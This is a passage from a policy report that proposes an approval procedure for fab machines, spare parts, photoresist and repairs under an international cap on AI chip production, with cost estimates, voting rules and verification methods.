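Article VI also lets the council limit how many AI chips members make each year, with room to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. But the draft doesn't connect this limit to its approval system, so Article VI doesn't require the council to check whether a new machine would take a fab above its share of the limit.

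It also has no specific provisions for spare parts, photoresist or service. Its definition of equipment includes lithography, etching, measuring, testing and packaging machines, and leaves the full list to an annex. A technical body would monitor "key inputs to chip production", which is not the same as approving deliveries. Another paragraph lets members trade freely in equipment for advanced chips that are not AI chips. Since the same EUV machine can print both kinds, a fab could buy one for phone processors and later switch to AI chips. The annex would have to define equipment by what it can make, regardless of the buyer's stated purpose.

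### What other proposals control

Few other plans cover the fab's suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements and found only two with export controls on fab equipment. The same two would also cap chip production. Three of the others include fab inspections, but the proposals focus mostly on monitoring chips that have already been made.

A plan outside that survey follows the same pattern. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would restrict exports of the best AI chips to states that had not satisfied international inspectors. The paper lists wafers, EUV machines and advanced optics as chokepoints, but the agreement itself would restrict access to chips.

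The survey's other proposal for controlling equipment does cover parts and materials. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international register of what a leading-edge fab needs. It would list EUV machines, optics and lasers, as well as photomasks, specialty photoresists, ultra-pure gases, and the quartz and silicon carbide parts inside process chambers. Companies would declare each transfer, and inspectors would audit suppliers and fabs.

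The register is meant to expose secret chip production. Officials could cut off a fab that broke the rules, but they would not have to approve each bottle of photoresist beforehand, and the register does not cover service engineers. None of these proposals sets out a procedure for approving parts, photoresist and repairs. The procedure below is therefore this report's own invention, and no government or research group backs it. It starts from the Iranian rules and changes those that would fail in a fab.

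### Deliveries instead of imports

Iran's channel covered only supplies from other countries, so an Iranian workshop could sell a listed part to an Iranian factory without reporting the sale through the channel. The IAEA partly closed this gap by monitoring the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

An import rule would leave a much wider gap under a chip cap, because the largest capped states would have their own toolmakers. A Chinese fab could buy etching machines from AMEC and an American fab could buy them from Lam Research, and neither purchase would cross a border. The rule would also give fabs a reason to replace foreign suppliers with domestic ones, so it would cover less of the trade every year.

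Approval therefore has to be tied to delivery. A capped fab could accept a controlled item, wherever it came from, only if the item had been approved or fell within an agreed allowance. The supplier and the fab would both be responsible for complying, so neither could blame the other. The rule would also cover machines that a company moved between its own fabs. If a fab made a controlled part in its own workshop, it would have to register the part before installing it.

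Scher and colleagues' rule also covers domestic suppliers, since it applies to transfers "within or between" member states. Washington would have to let Chinese officials review a sale between two Californian companies, and Beijing would have to let American officials review a sale in Shanghai. Neither government is likely to agree unless the other does.

The table shows how the main Iranian rules would change.

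| Question | Iranian channel | Capped fabs |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval? | Supplies from abroad | All controlled deliveries, including domestic ones |
| Who applies? | The exporter's government | The fab's operator, for all its suppliers |
| What must the application show? | The item, buyer, place and purpose | The same, plus the fab's capacity before and after |
| Who signs for the end use? | The buyer and an Iranian authority | The operator and its government |
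| How long does a review take? | 20 working days, or 30 with an extension | The same for new capacity, five days at most for other disputes |
| What if nobody replies? | Approval | Refusal for new capacity, approval for the rest |
| What can one objection do? | Block any proposal | Block new capacity only |
| Who checks afterwards? | The exporting state or the IAEA | Inspectors who answer to all the members |

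### Four routes

The Iranian channel put machine tools, materials and maintenance through the same review. A fab's supplies differ too much for a single review, and the holds on Iraqi oil parts showed that slow reviews work badly for repairs. Each of the four main kinds of supply needs its own approval route.

New machines would get a case-by-case review, much as in Vienna. They take a long time to build, so the review would cause little delay if the operator applied when it placed the order. Reviewers would put the machine into the capacity formula and compare the result with the cap. If the ten-machine fab in the earlier example were already at its cap, the operator would have to retire one machine before installing an eleventh. Used machines would get the same review. The operator would have a right to replace a worn-out machine with the same model, because otherwise the cap would shrink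 as machines aged.

Fabs would get spare parts by one-for-one exchange. Each fab would keep an agreed stock in a sealed on-site store. When a part failed, an engineer would fit a spare and hand over the broken part, and the supplier would send an identical one to restock the store. These exchanges would not require a vote, and the number of parts in the fab would never rise above the agreed stock. Scher and colleagues apply similar logic to AI chips. Their draft counts a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction, and it forbids salvaging components without permission.

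Some parts wear away and leave nothing to hand in, so they would need a yearly allowance based on each machine's maintenance records. If a supplier redesigned a part and the old version were no longer available, a technical panel would have to check that the new one didn't make the machine faster.

Each fab would have a yearly photoresist allowance. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest quotas for AI chips modelled on those of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets a yearly production limit for each controlled drug based on projected legitimate use. A photoresist allowance could likewise start from projected production. At the assumed 2 millilitres per exposure, the example fab needs about 31,000 litres a year.

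It would be better to set the allowance in exposures and convert it into litres for each product. If the fab's engineers cut the volume used per coat from 2 millilitres to 1.6, the same 31,000 litres would cover 25% more exposures. The fab would have to report such a change and accept fewer litres. Quarterly deliveries would also keep it from holding a whole year's supply at once.

Repairs would have standing permission, because service engineers can't apply for approval every time they open a panel. Their employer would register the engineers and keep a log of every job for inspectors. An upgrade would count as new capacity, because it can add as much output as several new machines. If a software update both fixed a fault and increased a machine's speed, the supplier could install it immediately but hold the machine at its registered speed until the review ended. This would work only if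 the fab could not remove the software limit on speed.

Some urgent needs will still fall outside all four routes. The draft treaty lets members move AI chips in a safety or security emergency and report it as soon as practicable. A similar rule could let a fab install an unlisted replacement, but require it to apply for approval within two working days and remove the replacement if the application is refused.

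### What a wait of 27 working days costs

Suppose one of the ten machines breaks down and the fab has no spare, so the part has to go through the Iranian procedure. An uncontested approval could take 27 working days, or about 38 calendar days. The idle machine would have contributed

220 wafers an hour × 24 hours × 0.8 ÷ 20 exposures = about 211 wafers a day.

The fab loses about 8,000 wafers over 38 days. Assuming a wafer sells for $15,000, that is $120 million in sales, or two-thirds of the price of a new EUV machine. In a contested case lasting 52 working days, the fab would lose over 15,000 wafers.

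One such wait cuts the year's output by about 1%. But if every machine had to wait once a year, the fab would lose about 80,000 wafers, a tenth of its production, even though no negotiator had decided to lower the cap.

The loss could be smaller. The other nine machines could make up all of it by running 89% of the time instead of 80%, though much of their idle time is probably necessary maintenance. The fab would also lose nothing if its cap were well below its capacity. Nine machines can process about 57,800 wafers a month, so a fab capped at 50,000 could still reach its cap while waiting for the part.

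Slow approvals would therefore give operators a reason to request more machines than they need, as insurance. Spare machines are especially bad for a cap because they let an operator exceed the limit as soon as it decides to cheat. Storing spare parts on site costs less and creates much less spare capacity.

### How many decisions a year

Nobody has published the number of controlled deliveries that the world's advanced fabs receive, so any estimate of the caseload rests on assumptions. Barnett and colleagues put the number of highly advanced fabs in the dozens. Suppose the agreement covers 40. The US government expected about 1,000 licence applications a year for American goods alone at three memory plants in China, or roughly 330 per plant, so 300 orders for parts per fab is probably not too high an assumption. The other figures in the table are guesses.

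| Supply | Assumed number per fab each year | Decisions if officials review everything | Decisions under the four routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machines | 5 orders | 200 | 200 |
| Upgrades | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| Parts | 300 orders, 5% of them not identical replacements | 12,000 | 600 |
| Photoresist | 12 deliveries, or one allowance and one revision | 480 | 80 |
| Service | 10 contracts | 400 | 0 |
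| Total | | 13,280 | 1,080 |

Reviewing everything would require about 53 decisions every working day. If each took 27 working days, over 1,400 cases would be open at any time. The Joint Commission planned for its working group to meet every three weeks, which would be far too infrequent for this volume.

The four routes reduce the total to about four decisions a working day, somewhat below the rate at which the UN received applications for Iraq's oil parts. Officials would still have to record about 12,000 exchanges of parts, but a clerk with a barcode scanner can do most of that. The total depends heavily on how often suppliers change their parts. If 20% of replacements were not identical, it would rise to 2,880 decisions.

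### A veto or approval by default

The draft treaty's rule makes sense for new machines and upgrades. Every council member would have to say yes, and silence would count as refusal. A machine approved by mistake can add wafers for many years and would be very hard to take back, whereas if one were delayed by mistake, the fab would grow somewhat less.

A country could use its veto to hold back a rival's industry and call it technical caution. No voting rule removes that temptation, but the agreement can limit the damage by giving fabs a right to identical replacements. A hostile member could then block a fab's expansion without being able to reduce its existing capacity.

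Wrongly refusing parts, photoresist or repairs does more harm than wrongly approving them, because a missing part can lead to the loss of 8,000 wafers, while an extra part goes into a store that inspectors count. Requests for these supplies would therefore be approved unless a government objected, and that government would have five working days to persuade the technical panel. The panel's decision would stand unless every council member voted to overturn it. Resolution 2231 protected the Joint Commission's recommendations in a similar way. Scher and colleagues would instead let any council member veto the technical body's decisions.

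An intelligence agency would dislike this, because it may know something about a shipment that it can't show to a panel of engineers. Under the Iranian rules, its government could have voted no. Here the government would lose only the power to stop a rival's repairs without giving a reason. If it had a serious suspicion, it could ask for an immediate inspection of the fab, and it would learn far more from that than from withholding a valve.

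### Who sits on the council

Iran's seat in Vienna let it see who was refusing its purchases, and capped states would want the same. If only the United States and China sat on the council, a majority vote would have to be unanimous. The Netherlands, which licenses exports of ASML's machines, and Japan, which licenses exports of most EUV photoresist, would have no vote, so the council could approve a delivery that the Dutch government then refused to license. Both countries should therefore have seats, and so should South Korea, because its companies run many of the fabs.

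Supplier governments earn money from approvals, so they might approve too much. This matters little for new capacity, where one sceptical member can block approval. A bigger problem is that five veto holders are harder to satisfy than two. Scher and colleagues keep their council small so that it can act quickly, and would invite selected other governments to join its debates without a vote. The council's size hardly matters for ordinary parts and materials, because the panel decides on those.

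Taiwan is the hardest case. A cap that left out TSMC's fabs would have little effect, but China would almost certainly refuse to take part alongside Taiwan as an equal. The draft treaty cites a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it says it follows the NPT's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the agency. A similar arrangement could bring inspectors into TSMC's fabs.

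Taiwan may find this council harder to accept than inspectors, because the council would also decide what TSMC may buy, and China would have a vote while Taiwan would not. Taiwan could reasonably see this as a way for China to cut off supplies to its most important industry. The separate routes would help, since China could not veto spare parts or photoresist. Letting operators apply directly would also help, because TSMC could get a machine repaired without anyone having to settle Taiwan's legal status. But China could still block new fabs in Taiwan, and Taiwan would have no veto over anything in China, so it would probably want the United States to promise in writing to vote on its behalf.

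### Trade secrets

A fab's supply records would reveal more than an application to the Iranian channel did, including how fast the fab is expanding, which process it is improving and how often its machines fail. TSMC, Samsung and SMIC compete with one another, and Chinese toolmakers would learn a lot from records of ASML machine failures. A promise of confidentiality with no penalty for breaking it, like the one in the Iran deal, would not be enough.

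Governments on the council would therefore see a summary with the type of item, the place, and the fab's capacity before and after, while the technical panel would see the full file. The draft treaty has stricter rules for AI training code. Staff may review it on site under supervision, with a log of who has seen what, and inspectors may not take storage devices away. The same rules could work for maintenance records.

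A government may refuse to vote on a summary it can't check, especially when a rival's fab supplied the figures. It could send named engineers to read the file on the same terms, and the agreement could bar them from working for a competitor for some years afterwards. That would discourage casual leaks but not a determined spy. The exchange route reduces the problem more reliably, because most of its records need only a part number and a date.

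### The list of controlled items

A list of every supply would be enormous. According to the OECD, as cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), chip production can take more than a thousand steps, and some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals. An item belongs on the list only if few companies make it, fabs can't easily replace it, and its use gives some indication of output. EUV machines, their main modules and EUV photoresist meet all three criteria, but ordinary cleaning chemicals don't.

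The list would also have to keep up with new products, such as vapour photoresist, and not stall as Iran's lists apparently did. Scher and colleagues propose a useful way to make quick changes, though they don't apply it to fab supplies. The head of their technical body can change some urgent limits, such as those on AI training, for thirty days. The change then lapses unless the council agrees to it.

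For fab supplies, the default could be reversed, so that the panel could list an item at once and it would stay listed unless the council voted to remove it. Capped states would fear that the panel would keep adding items until a fab could buy nothing freely. Two limits would ease most of that fear. A newly listed material would start with an allowance equal to the fab's current use, so listing it would not cause a shortage, and the panel could list only items that passed the three tests. Members would still argue about whether an item passed, but production could continue while they did.

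### Checking deliveries

An approval procedure would inherit a weakness of export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can verify who is using an item after the sale, and for what, but don't provide a way to do it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides such checks on AI chips into three: where the chip is, who has it and what they do with it. It considers government officials, exporters and accredited auditors as possible inspectors.

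The location of a fab's lithography machines is the easiest of these to check, because ASML says it can tell when a machine stops reporting. Parts and photoresist need to be checked as they arrive. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors weigh large vehicles leaving certain former missile plants, and X-ray some of them, without entering the site. Inspectors at a fab could check deliveries at the loading dock and match each controlled crate with its approval, without entering the cleanroom.

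A small part can fit in an engineer's bag, though, and software can arrive over a network. Inspectors would therefore compare what suppliers sent, what passed the gate and what the machines recorded. If the example fab received enough photoresist for 1.28 million exposures in a month, used none of its existing stock and logged 1.4 million exposures, someone would have to explain the extra 120,000. The fab might have applied a thinner coat or received an unrecorded delivery.

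Records can match and still be false if the supplier and the fab are cheating together, perhaps on their government's orders. Such collusion is most plausible with domestic suppliers, so inspectors would also need access to those suppliers' factories. Employees could reveal cheating too. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to work and suitable for checking claims about chip production. Hundreds of technicians would know about a false set of books, though whether any of them would dare to report it depends on the country.

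### If a major party leaves

Scher and colleagues dropped the presumption of approval for equipment because a party that withdraws keeps its machines. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should, at a minimum, let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime. But China already has hundreds of DUV machines, so an agreement that excluded China would not cap much.

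The approval procedure could at least mean that a state has little in reserve when it leaves the agreement. The agreement could require a year's notice, during which repairs would continue but the council would approve no new capacity for that state. Standing permission for foreign engineers would end on the last day of the notice period. If deliveries were quarterly, a fab would then have at most about three months of photoresist at full production, plus the parts in its sealed store.

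The departing party might instead be a supplier. If the Netherlands left, or the United States left and forbade exports of American components, fabs in every other member state would lose supplies they need. Large stocks would protect them but would also make it easier for a state with fabs to leave. Stocks of six months of parts and three months of photoresist might be a tolerable compromise.

Any threat to cut off supplies also encourages states to make their own, as South Korea did with hydrogen fluoride, and each success weakens the threat. A firm right to repairs and replacements would reduce that incentive while the agreement lasted, but it would not persuade China to stop developing lithography machines. Within ten or fifteen years, China might lose very little by leaving, and other members would have to rely on the year's notice and on inspectors seeing the extra machines arrive.
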